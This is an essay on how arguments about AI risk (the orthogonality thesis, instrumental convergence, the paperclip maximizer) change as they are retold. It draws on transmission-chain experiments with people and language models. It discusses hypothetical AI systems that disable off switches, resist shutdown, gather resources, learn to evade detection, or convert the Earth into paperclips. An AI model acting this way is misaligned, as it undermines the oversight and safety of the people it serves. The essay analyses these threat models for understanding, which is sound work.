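# How arguments about AI risk change as they are retold

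## What changes when an argument is retold

The best-known arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) go back to a few papers and books published between 2006 and 2014. Most people know these arguments from summaries, talks, videos, news reports or forum posts. People who retell an argument, whether supporters or critics, have to shorten it and use words their audience will follow, and they often change the claim in the process. Their audience then accepts or rejects the version it heard, which may be easier to refute or more frightening than the original.

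The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "orthogonality thesis", a claim about intelligence and final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that an agent with "more or less any final goal" could "in principle" have "more or less any level of intelligence", and he added in the paper's abstract that the thesis holds "with some caveats". The blogger kwnorton, in *Intelligence Is Separate From Knowledge*, credits Bostrom with the view that intelligence and final goals are independent, and writes that intelligence is "not at all related to motivation".

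Bostrom's sentence is about which combinations of intelligence and motivation could exist, while the blogger's is about how the two go together in actual minds, which doesn't follow from what is possible. Similarly, a person of almost any height could in principle play basketball for a living, but that doesn't mean height has nothing to do with basketball careers.

### The argument behind most of the retellings

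Most of the disputed versions restate all or part of one four-step argument. Its main early authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Stephen Omohundro, and Bostrom at Oxford.

1. People could build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a chapter that appeared in 2008, argued that most people underestimate the power such systems would have.
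2. The goals of such a system could differ from human goals, a premise that Yudkowsky left largely implicit and that Bostrom stated as a thesis in 2012.
3. Systems with many different goals would find it useful to stay switched on and to gather resources, as Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued and as Bostrom argued again in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence".
4. A very capable system with the wrong goals could therefore do catastrophic harm without any hostility towards people, which Bostrom argued at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

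The mathematician Olle Häggström traces the expectation of superhuman machines further back, to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021).

The step about survival and resources is the least intuitive of the four. An article in Scientific American explains it with a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so disabling the off switch makes the coffee more likely to arrive. The robot would have this reason to stay on without any fear of death, and almost any other errand would give it the same reason.

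As early as the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described how people skip a step in these arguments. In what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This skips the question of whether the system would want to bake them. His first example of the fallacy came from his own side. It was the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and that we should therefore not build one. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, an entry by Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats the cheesecake example but leaves out the one about wiping out humanity.

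Critics shorten the argument too. Müller and Cannon, in the 2021 paper that Häggström was answering, reduced it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and "any level of intelligence can go with any goals". They concluded that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Their version drops "more or less" from the premise about goals and omits instrumental convergence, the step about survival and resources. Häggström, who defends the argument, still accepted their version as a fair outline of how many researchers think, though he brought instrumental convergence back in when he needed it for his reply.

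### Five questions for comparing two versions

A qualifier is a word or clause that limits a claim, such as "most", "could" or "in principle". People retelling an argument drop qualifiers more easily than nouns, and the omissions are easy to overlook. A reader can find them by asking five questions: how many agents the claim covers, how certain it is, under what conditions it holds, how the harm comes about, and whether the speaker is reporting a possibility, a test or an event.

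Retelling an argument can widen the range of agents it covers. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, presents instrumental convergence as a result about capable, goal-directed agents "whatever their terminal goal". It then quotes Bostrom's formulation, which covers "a wide range of final goals" and speaks of "many intelligent agents". The paper's phrase rules out exceptions that Bostrom's wording allows, such as an agent whose final goal is its own shutdown. But the paper is not solely responsible for the wider claim, because Bostrom wrote "almost any intelligent agent" in the sentence leading up to his formulation.

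How certain a claim sounds often depends on small words that can be lost in retelling. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Drew Clark prints parts of a conversation he had with ChatGPT about AI takeover. The chatbot's answer, as he reproduces it, was that "under some assumptions" a huge range of harmless objectives "can produce incentives" for self-preservation and for acquiring resources. Clark's own summary, a little further down, is that almost any sufficiently capable system "will converge" on such sub-goals regardless of its objective. He was careful enough to keep "almost any" and "sufficiently capable", but he dropped "can" and the mention of assumptions.

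A retelling can add a forecast in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) gives the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's exact words, including "in principle". A few lines later, the article attributes to him the further assumption that researchers would "soon" create a superintelligence. The orthogonality and convergence theses don't depend on when superintelligence is created, and Bostrom's 2012 paper gives no date for it.

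When a retelling drops an argument's conditions, a claim about future machines can become a claim about present ones. Omohundro wrote that certain tendencies will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The second condition matters as much as the first, since his stated purpose was to show that such systems need careful design. A blogger who thought the worry misguided found his paper through a Vox article. The resulting post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), summarises the paper as being about "AIs of the kind we already have", whose goals "will always justify the means". This summary omits both conditions, so an existing chess program is enough to refute it.

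Two years earlier, Omohundro had similarly simplified his own argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced it to a chess player that should avoid being turned off because it can't play chess once it is off. "So chess robots should be self-protective", he concluded. Readers who know the original paper will supply the missing conditions, but others will think of the chess programs they have used, which don't try to avoid being turned off.

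The question about mechanism needs two terms. Outer misalignment means that the designers specify the wrong goal. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and punished it for collisions of the front bumper, so it started driving backward. Inner misalignment means that training produces a system with a goal other than the one the designers specified. Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* describes trainers who punish an AI whenever it does something bad in a test, hoping it will learn not to do bad things, when it might instead learn not to get caught.

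A better choice of reward would have fixed the vacuum cleaner. It is harder to say what would fix the AI in the second example, because the trainers had the right goal in mind all along. The distinction is not sharp, because trainers can punish only what they detect, so one could also say that they specified the wrong goal without noticing. Yudkowsky had already drawn a similar distinction in his draft, between "philosophical failure" (building the wrong thing) and "technical failure" (building something that does not work the way its makers think), and called the border between them thin. Still, swapping one mechanism for the other in a retelling changes what would count as a solution.

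The vacuum cleaner story also illustrates the last question, because it is an anecdote about something that happened. Researchers do put AI systems into staged situations and penalise bad behaviour, but the passage in Persuasion says only that a system "might" learn to avoid detection. Someone who retells this as "AI systems learned not to get caught" has turned a possibility into an event by dropping little more than the word "might".

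### Drift and its look-alikes

Drift is a change in an argument's claims that comes from retelling it rather than from a stated and reasoned revision. Finding drift requires a source statement, which is the earliest written version of the argument that anyone can find, with its date. A difference in wording alone does not count as drift.

Much of the difference is harmless shortening. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the orthogonality thesis as "roughly" the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. Taken alone, that would be close to the blogger's version, but the same sentence adds that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, a point Bostrom also made. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) qualifies the claim with one adverb, calling intelligence and final goals "logically independent". The Alignment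 Forum entry *Orthogonality Thesis* says the thesis "just asserts" that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips, and that it contains nice ones too. A workable test is whether the short version supports a conclusion that the long version rules out, and none of these three does.

A shortened claim can also be harmless in its original context but misleading when copied without it. An encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, by Pablo and Leo (2021), opens with the statement that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent". The next sentence restores the qualifier "could in principle". Readers who see both sentences get the thesis more or less right, but anyone who copies only the first passes on a different claim.

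*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a criticism of AI risk scenarios, describes them as resting on an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms. This is a good objection to anyone who holds that the two are separate in the minds we know. But Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, so facts about organisms do not count against it directly. The critic can reply that if the thesis establishes only that such agents are possible, predicting danger requires something more, and evidence about how minds actually come to have values is relevant to that. The phrase "absolute separation" makes this real dispute harder to see.

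Sometimes a writer revises an argument openly, announcing the change and giving a reason. Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea in 2012 but not his word "drive", explaining in a footnote that it suggests a psychological tug of the kind people feel. He added that his treatment also differed in more substantial ways. Readers can compare the two versions and decide whether the change was an improvement.

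The most awkward cases are those where the source was already ambiguous. Bostrom's 2012 paper restricts the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible, but its next section refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals" that the thesis implies, so a writer who calls the two independent can cite him. The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. Müller and Cannon objected that it means general cognitive ability in the premise that machines will escape control, but skill at reaching given goals in the premise that intelligence can be combined with any goal. Häggström answered that both premises need only the second meaning. If he is right, the ambiguity in the original does not undermine the argument.

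*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about a defence of the orthogonality thesis. The defence argues that AI could conceivably have strange motivations, and concludes that we "cannot rely on" a superintelligent agent being moral. The post takes this conclusion to imply a risk large enough to matter in practice. That is a natural reading, but "cannot rely on" may also mean only that nobody has proved the agent would be moral, so someone who retells the argument using the stronger reading has not clearly misreported it.

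Some authors put several claims under one name, with much the same result. In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied. Yudkowsky listed several statements under "orthogonality thesis", including that intelligence can serve any "compact" goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the other statements full of jargon, and assumed that they all meant about the same thing. But someone can deny that AIs are automatically nice and still believe that some goals would not last in a very intelligent mind. Bostrom had deliberately avoided relying on the claim about internalism. He wrote that his thesis could hold even if moral facts do motivate everyone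 who fully understands them. Anyone who reported after this exchange that Caplan accepts the orthogonality thesis would have to say which statement he accepted.

### What the earliest text can settle

A source statement shows what its author wrote, and so whether a later speaker can attribute a claim to that author. Dates need some care, because a text may be older than the year in its citation. The text usually cited as Yudkowsky (2008) has a draft dated August 31, 2006, and Omohundro put *The Basic AI Drives* online in 2007, though people now cite it as a 2008 paper.

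Being the first to make a claim is no evidence that it is true. Yudkowsky wrote in his draft that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works on the subject that he could cite, and few others had yet published work that could correct his mistakes. Later authors have sometimes improved on the early wording or found mistakes that accurate quotation would have preserved. For example, the philosopher Gallow argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent but that seeking power is not among them, and quoting Bostrom correctly does not answer that argument.

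## Experiments on messages passed from person to person and from model to model

Comparing a source statement with a later version shows that the claim changed, but rarely at which retelling. The later writer may have read the original, a news report about it, or a comment on the news report. In 2006, for example, a large trial found that a diet lower in fat and richer in fruit and vegetables had little effect on certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. Journalists turned this into the claim that food has little to do with health. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) point out in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* that it is hard to tell afterwards whether a given journalist misread the study or copied someone else's mistake.

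Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, in which an experimenter gives a message to one person, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The experimenter keeps every version and can see at which link a detail disappeared or changed. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in his book *Remembering* (1932). His British participants retold a Native American story, gradually altering it until it fitted their own cultural expectations.

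Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors distinguish two problems in such a chain. The first, the summary effect, is that anyone who shortens a text leaves things out, even when working directly from the original. The second, the telephone effect, is that errors pile up because each person works from the previous person's version.

### Fifteen chains about a disputed chemical

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied Bartlett's method to a message about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. In each of 15 sessions, the first participant spent three minutes reading each of six articles about triclosan from the first page of Google results. The first participant then talked about triclosan with a second for as long as the two of them liked. Then the first left, a third came in, and the second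 passed on what they had heard. The researchers transcribed the conversations and asked all the participants about triclosan's danger before and after they took part.

The researchers invited 12 people to each session, but some did not turn up, so the chains had between 7 and 12 members. The analysis stops at the tenth member, and five of the 15 chains ended before that. The body of the paper says "up to 10 participants", but its abstract refers to "10-subject" chains, and *The social dynamics of risk perception* (2021), a conference abstract about the same experiment, also gives every chain ten people. The missing "up to" in both abstracts is a small example of information lost in retelling, but it does not affect the findings.

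To measure content, the researchers listed 61 units of information that came up in the conversations, such as the claim that triclosan causes heart disease in mice. In the chain they describe in most detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 units and the second repeated 13 of them. Only three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. Members of the chain also introduced seven new units, two of which reached the end.

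Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, a unit had a probability of about 0.2 of disappearing at each further position. The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. The messages in one chain came to be about Greenpeace protests, those in another about breast-feeding, and those in a third about environmental damage.

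The tone of the message lasted better than its content. Two coders marked every sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive sentences became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones disappeared faster. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 24% of the initial number of negative sentences remained at the tenth position, compared with 11% for positive ones.

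Part of the reason is that speakers slanted the message towards their own opinion. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and people who did not tended to drop the alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners in turn moved towards the slant of the message they received, with a stronger correlation of 0.55. The researchers put both tendencies into a simulation, in which each simulated person updates by the rule

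new judgement = old judgement + s × (signal − old judgement).

Judgements run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous). The signal is the negative share of all positive and negative statements in the message, and s measures how easily people are swayed. The researchers estimated s at about 0.45 from their own data, so someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a signal of 0.8 moves to 0.58. That person then retells the message, randomly adding or dropping statements with odds that depend on the new judgement.

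When every simulated person started out worried, a message with ten positive and ten negative statements soon became alarming, and its original balance had no lasting effect on anyone. "Amplification" in this model means that a group exaggerates what it already believed, so a chain of people who think a danger is overblown would make a warning milder with each retelling.

The real chains mixed people of different opinions. Most of the chains leaned towards alarm, but they also started from alarming material. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues used the same six articles in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020), and counted 36% of the sentences as negative and 9% as positive.

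### Going back to the original

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether the kind of danger affects how a message changes as people pass it on. People dread a danger more if it is catastrophic, if they cannot control it and if they did not choose to face it. The study compared nuclear energy, whose accidents fit this description, with food additives, which do not. The 154 participants formed 14 chains, seven on each topic. The first person in each chain read four documents of about 1,500 words in all, with 21 statements on each side, and wrote a message for the next person.

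Of the statements that took a side, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the additive chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains, and Jagiello and Hills concluded that dread speeds up amplification. But their direct test of whether the two topics changed differently along the chain found no significant difference (p = 0.622), which weakens that conclusion. The data are better evidence that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than that they became negative faster.

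At the sixth position, the researchers split every chain into two branches. In one branch, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original documents. Access to the originals made the messages much more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20%, against 61% without them (p = 0.003). People who had the originals also introduced more new statements (78% against 41%), probably because they put back material that earlier people had dropped.

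But their messages about nuclear energy were still negative. The two branches did not differ significantly in negativity (p = 0.157), and messages in both were more negative than those at the first position. Jagiello and Hills took this to mean that going back to balanced information does not reduce the bias.

This null result is weak because it compares only seven messages with seven others. With so few chains, even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance, so rereading may have reduced negativity somewhat. The data do show that it did not return negativity to its starting level. The result on accuracy is firmer because it uses all 14 chains and the difference is large. In the additive chains, negativity had not risen significantly before rereading, so there was little increase to reverse.

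A person can return to the source, repeat its facts correctly and still pick out mainly the frightening ones. Jagiello and Hills suggest that the fifth person's message had already influenced what the sixth looked for. Participants who already knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages and changed their own view of the danger less.

### How long a statement lasts

Jagiello and Hills also estimated that a statement disappeared between one person and the next 37% of the time for nuclear energy and 35% of the time for food additives. If a statement about nuclear energy has the same 37% chance of disappearing at each retelling, about 40% of statements would survive two retellings (0.63²) and about 10% would survive five (0.63⁵).

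The calculation assumes that statements are lost at the same rate at every link, and that a statement that has survived several links is no more or less likely than any other to survive the next one. Neither assumption is quite right, and the result depends on them a good deal. Suppose that half the statements are memorable and disappear with probability 0.10 at each link, while the other half are forgettable and disappear with probability 0.64. The average loss at the first link is still 37%. But after five links, 59% of the memorable statements and fewer than 1% of the forgettable ones remain, so about 30% of all statements survive, compared with 10% under a constant loss rate.

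The loss rate can also change along the chain, as it did in the triclosan experiment. A unit that got past the first two positions in that experiment would then have a loss rate of 0.2 per link, and so about a 33% chance of surviving five more links.

A statement that survives may still be wrong, since Jagiello and Hills put the probability of distortion at 43% for each retelling of a message about nuclear energy. A useful first estimate is that 10% of a list of claims would remain after five people had passed it on, but it doesn't show which ones.

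### What happens to a conclusion

The chains about chemicals and power plants carried loose collections of claims. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West used texts closer to arguments: the abstracts of 16 papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An abstract reports who took part in a study, what the researchers did and measured, and what they concluded. Paid workers cut each abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000. Other workers cut that version to 500, and the chain continued to 250, 125 and finally 64. Each abstract went through eight such chains. A control group shortened the original abstract directly to each of these lengths, so the researchers could separate the effect of repeated retelling from the effect of shortening.

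The conclusion deteriorated most in the chain of summaries. Chain summaries gave it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Facts about the participants, such as their age and sex, made up a larger share of what the chain summaries preserved than of what the direct summaries preserved.

One abstract described a study in which coffee drinkers died more often than other people, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries in one chain grew shorter, this adjustment became less clear, and the last summary contradicted the paper. Phrases such as "if the agent is optimal" or "unless explicitly counteracted" qualify arguments about AI in the same way. Without such qualifications, the remaining words support a different conclusion.

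Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that key phrases which had lasted through one summary became more likely to last through the next, while the facts they expressed became less likely to. A summary can therefore contain a paper's terms without its findings, just as a writer can go on using the term "orthogonality thesis" after losing track of what the thesis claims.

Workers who started from the best of the previous summaries generally kept the facts at least as well as those who started from the original abstract, although the conclusion was again an exception. A good plain summary is easier to understand than a page of jargon, so the next person makes fewer mistakes. Workers who knew more about medicine lost fewer facts than others when they read the original abstract, but this advantage was not significant within the chains. The researchers suspect that earlier workers had already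 introduced the errors by then.

Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases lost fewer facts in later steps than looser paraphrases of similar quality. This gives some support for quoting a qualifier instead of rewording it, though the researchers warn that counting key phrases only roughly measures how closely a summary follows its source.

### Retelling, sharing and stress

The lean towards bad news also appears when people retell ordinary news. According to Penn Today, Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim analysed data from 11,000 participants and found that people further from the original story select facts, add their own interpretation and lean towards the negative. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022), an article about the same research, adds that retellings lose factual detail as they gain opinion.

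Online, though, people often share a story without rewriting it. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested whether the same kinds of content spread well when people retell a story and when they share it unchanged. He wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of a story about a hospital disease outbreak, for instance, traced the infection to contaminated faeces in the toilets, while the other mentioned only that people could catch it by touch. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in chains of three rewrote a story as if they were telling it to a friend. In the second, another 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories on social media.

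A negative detail helped a story survive retelling and made people more willing to share it. A detail about a threat helped only with retelling, and a disgusting detail helped with neither. These retelling results come from Acerbi's main analysis, which covered everything people remembered from the story. When he looked only at the detail that differed, threats no longer had an advantage, but disgust did. The experiments also used just one story for each kind of content, and participants in the second experiment only stated an intention to share.

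Even so, the distinction between sharing and restating is useful for following an argument about AI. People who share a paper or a talk influence which version others see, but they don't change its words, so drift has to come from people who restate it.

A reader's state of mind also affects what they pass on, and stress can make their messages less alarming rather than more. Popovic and her co-authors put half of their participants under stress by having them give a job-interview speech and do mental arithmetic in front of two interviewers who showed no emotion. The other half did a quiet written version. Everyone then read the six triclosan articles and wrote a message about them for another person. Concern about triclosan rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the stressed group and by 23 points in the other. In the stressed group's messages, 37% of statements were negative, compared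 with 43% in the other group's.

The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, because Popovic and colleagues tested a single retelling rather than a chain of them. It is also unclear whether there was any amplification to reduce, by the measure used in the original triclosan study. Going by the group averages, about 77% of the non-neutral statements in the unstressed group's messages were negative, compared with 81% in the articles.

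The stressful task also had nothing to do with triclosan, and people who already felt more stressed at the start of the study wrote more negative messages. The researchers expect a different result when the risk itself causes the stress, as it would for someone shaken by an article about AI. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that fear of AI would make a retelling calmer.

### Chains of language models

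A language model can take any place in a chain of retellings. Perez and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). Texts drifted towards certain common properties, more strongly when the instructions were open-ended than when they were narrow. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues translated texts repeatedly. Errors accumulated, and careful prompting reduced but did not eliminate them. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced.

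In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built much longer chains with a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every condition. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of the earlier steps received the latest version and an instruction to share the "important parts" with the next AI agent.

For their first study, they wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries and tracked 26 items in it. On average, about nine of these, or 34%, survived all 100 steps. Most of the losses occurred in the first 20 steps, and after that the text hardly changed. A constant rate of loss could not produce this pattern, since even 5% per step would leave less than 1% after 100 steps. Some items were evidently much more likely to survive than others.

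The details kept in the retellings were mainly names, places and the sum of money. Percentages, quotations and hedges were dropped quickly. The two hedges were a councilman's claim that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's admission of "concerns" about competing priorities. When the researchers finally asked the model at the end of the chain to present the text to a human reader, it could not restore the missing details because it had no access to the original.

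In their other studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara used texts that differed in certainty, emotion and balance. The chains moved all of these towards the same analytical style, with moderate confidence and little feeling. When a text contained competing arguments, the chains kept the strong ones and dropped weaker but valid points. Human readers rated the final versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but they remembered fewer facts from them and found them less balanced.

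People made messages more alarming and their chains diverged, whereas the model chains became calmer and more alike. A model chain might make a heavily hedged forecast sound firmer and an overconfident one milder. But some of the similarity is unsurprising, because every link was a copy of the same model with the same instruction. A chain of different models, or one that alternated between models and people, might not settle on a single style.

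The instruction may also explain much of the loss. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review extended in 2026 to 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, sets out six conditions that such studies should meet. One is that researchers must not tell the models to produce the behaviour they are looking for. However, 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. Among studies of how information and misinformation spread that gave enough detail to judge, only about a third met this condition. Six recent models also correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases.

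The reviewers then reran five well-known experiments under stricter conditions and reported that some effects vanished or reversed, including the decay of messages in the telephone game. They had criticised earlier telephone games, including the one by Perez and colleagues, for telling the models only to paraphrase, whereas people take in a message, connect it with what they already believe and express it afresh.

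This criticism applies only partly to Ghafouri and Ferrara. *The PIMMUR Principles* is mainly about simulations that stand in for human society, while Ghafouri and Ferrara studied what happens when models pass text to other models, so their models don't need to resemble people. But asking for the "important parts" a hundred times amounts to asking for the text to be cut a hundred times. A chain told to keep every qualification might keep far more, so the 34% is best read as a result for this model under this instruction.

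### From chemicals to arguments about AI

A limited search found no chain experiment, with people or with models, that used a message about AI risk. The closest are the experiments on triclosan, nuclear energy and the medical abstracts, and only some of their results are likely to apply to AI risk.

Arguments about AI risk probably also lose much of their content in the first few retellings, since heavy early losses appeared in both the human conversations about triclosan and the model chains, despite the very different set-ups. If so, the first popular summary of a paper matters more than the fifth, because most of the loss happens there. The first summary has even more influence outside the laboratory, because a popular article can become the source for thousands of others, whereas each version in these experiments went to one or two people at most.

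People who retell arguments about AI risk should slant them towards their own opinions as well. Those who worry about the risk and those who doubt it mostly talk to people who agree with them, and in the triclosan simulations like-minded chains produced the strongest exaggeration. The same paper would probably come to sound more frightening as worried people retold it and sillier as sceptics did.

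The survival rates are harder to apply to arguments, because an argument fails if it loses a premise it needs, whereas a message about triclosan can lose half its claims and still be about triclosan. The argument behind most warnings about AI has four steps. If each step had a 0.63 probability of surviving a retelling, independently of the others, all four would survive only about 16% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the steps are logically connected. Someone who has understood why a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its off switch can work out that step again after forgetting the wording. A person who has not understood it may fill the gap with a more familiar idea, as Bartlett's participants did with the story. Nobody has measured how often that happens with arguments of this kind.

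The participants also had less at stake than most people who write about AI. They were casual readers or unfamiliar with the subject, most could not look up the original, and nobody was going to contradict them in public. Writers on AI can usually check the source, and their critics often do. But many of these writers want to persuade, and the participants had no particular reason to.

The biggest gap is that the measures of alarm in the triclosan and nuclear studies would not capture a change from "could" to "will". Coders marked each statement as positive, negative or neutral, so "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "AI will cause a catastrophe" would both count as negative. Ghafouri and Ferrara did track hedges separately, but the library article contained only two.

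## The paperclip maximizer: from worthless goals to a literal instruction

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips and factories, and people die because it has a use for their atoms. In one widespread version, the literal-instruction story, people tell an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too literally. The earliest known texts, from 2003, contain no such instruction.

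Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the example an exact definition. The AI has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Here the number is the total time that all paperclips last over the lifetime of the universe:

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

where t₁ is the number of seconds the first paperclip exists, t₂ the number for the second, and so on. The AI always takes the action that it expects to make U largest. The single goal is only a simplification. Yudkowsky has explained elsewhere that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would lead to the same results, but one goal makes the mechanics easier to follow.

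The definition covers what the AI does once it has the goal, but not how it got the goal. Most of the later disagreement is about where the goal came from.

### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known public mention is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group about radical future technologies. He wrote that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems "stupid" to us only because we judge it with "our full moral architectures". In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an agent by the researcher Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that could be extremely effective and hostile without being sentient.

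In the message, Yudkowsky was concerned that an AI that wanted paperclips would have a mind containing little besides intelligence, and that little would therefore be left if it replaced us. He did not explain how an AI would come to want paperclips.

Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used them to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Like Yudkowsky in his message, Bostrom didn't explain where the goal came from.

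Later in the paper, Bostrom listed among the risks of superintelligence the possibility that well-meaning programmers would make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". He wrote that the result could be an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which starts turning first the Earth and then growing parts of space into factories.

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the programmers are trying to give the AI a philanthropic goal, and paperclips, which nobody wants, stand for whatever they produce when they fail. In the literal-instruction version, a factory owner orders paperclips and gets far too many. He has made a different mistake, because he did want some paperclips.

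The paper still gives the literal reading some support. Shortly after the paperclips, Bostrom described a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human life. He then warned us to be "careful about what we wish for", since a superintelligence might grant it. The warning fits the false utopia best, but a reader who connects it with the paperclips two sentences earlier gets a story about a wish. Bostrom had discussed badly worded requests separately, and suggested that a superintelligence could help work out what people meant by them. Critics later used much the same idea against the literal story.

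### Who used it first

On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew, he was the first to use paperclips this way. Wikipedia credits Bostrom. In 2026 a forum user asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look for evidence in the archives.

According to Claude's report, Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paper is missing from an archived copy of his website from 29 July but appears in one from 5 August. Yudkowsky's message predates the conference by about four and a half months. Its date is fairly secure, because it is archived under March 2003 and another reader who looked it up earlier gave the same day and wording. But people usually write conference papers months before presenting them, so Bostrom may have written his example before March.

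Claude also reported finding no earlier mention of paperclips on the Extropians list or on SL4, which Yudkowsky founded. This is weaker evidence, because SL4 alone has more than 21,000 messages and a search for paperclips would miss a message that described the idea with a different object. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller version, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Claude found no sign that anyone had found it.

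The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's texts in his paper but credited nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in passing, as if he expected readers to understand. The idea may already have been circulating, or he may have thought it needed no introduction.

The account of the origin on the community's reference page has changed more than once. An older version, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with the first description. The edits shown in LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* replace this with conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then with Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list. On present evidence, Yudkowsky made the first known public mention, and Bostrom gave the first known explanation of how an AI might end up with such a goal. Either could have taken the example from the other, or they could have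 arrived at it separately.

### Bostrom's factory

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed paperclips with two other goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. He added that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values. This gave a reason to expect something like the paperclip goal, which in 2003 had only been a possibility, if a team tried to give an AI human-like values and failed. Bostrom did not claim that anyone would choose to build such an AI.

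Bostrom also addressed the obvious remedy of asking for a fixed number. Suppose an AI's only goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it can still check the count and whether every paperclip meets the specifications. If it is 99.9% sure, and another check would make it 99.99% sure, the check raises its estimated chance of success by 0.0009. An AI with no other goal will take even that tiny gain if checking has no downside, and will then look for the next check and the resources to carry it out. Bostrom specified that there must be "no relevant cost to the agent". An AI that also aimed to limit its electricity use, for example, would stop at some point.

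Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom retold the story with an AI "designed to manage production in a factory". Its final goal is to maximise the manufacture of paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He used the example to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. He noted that some of the paperclips would be part of the intended outcome in this case, whereas none were in the 2003 paper.

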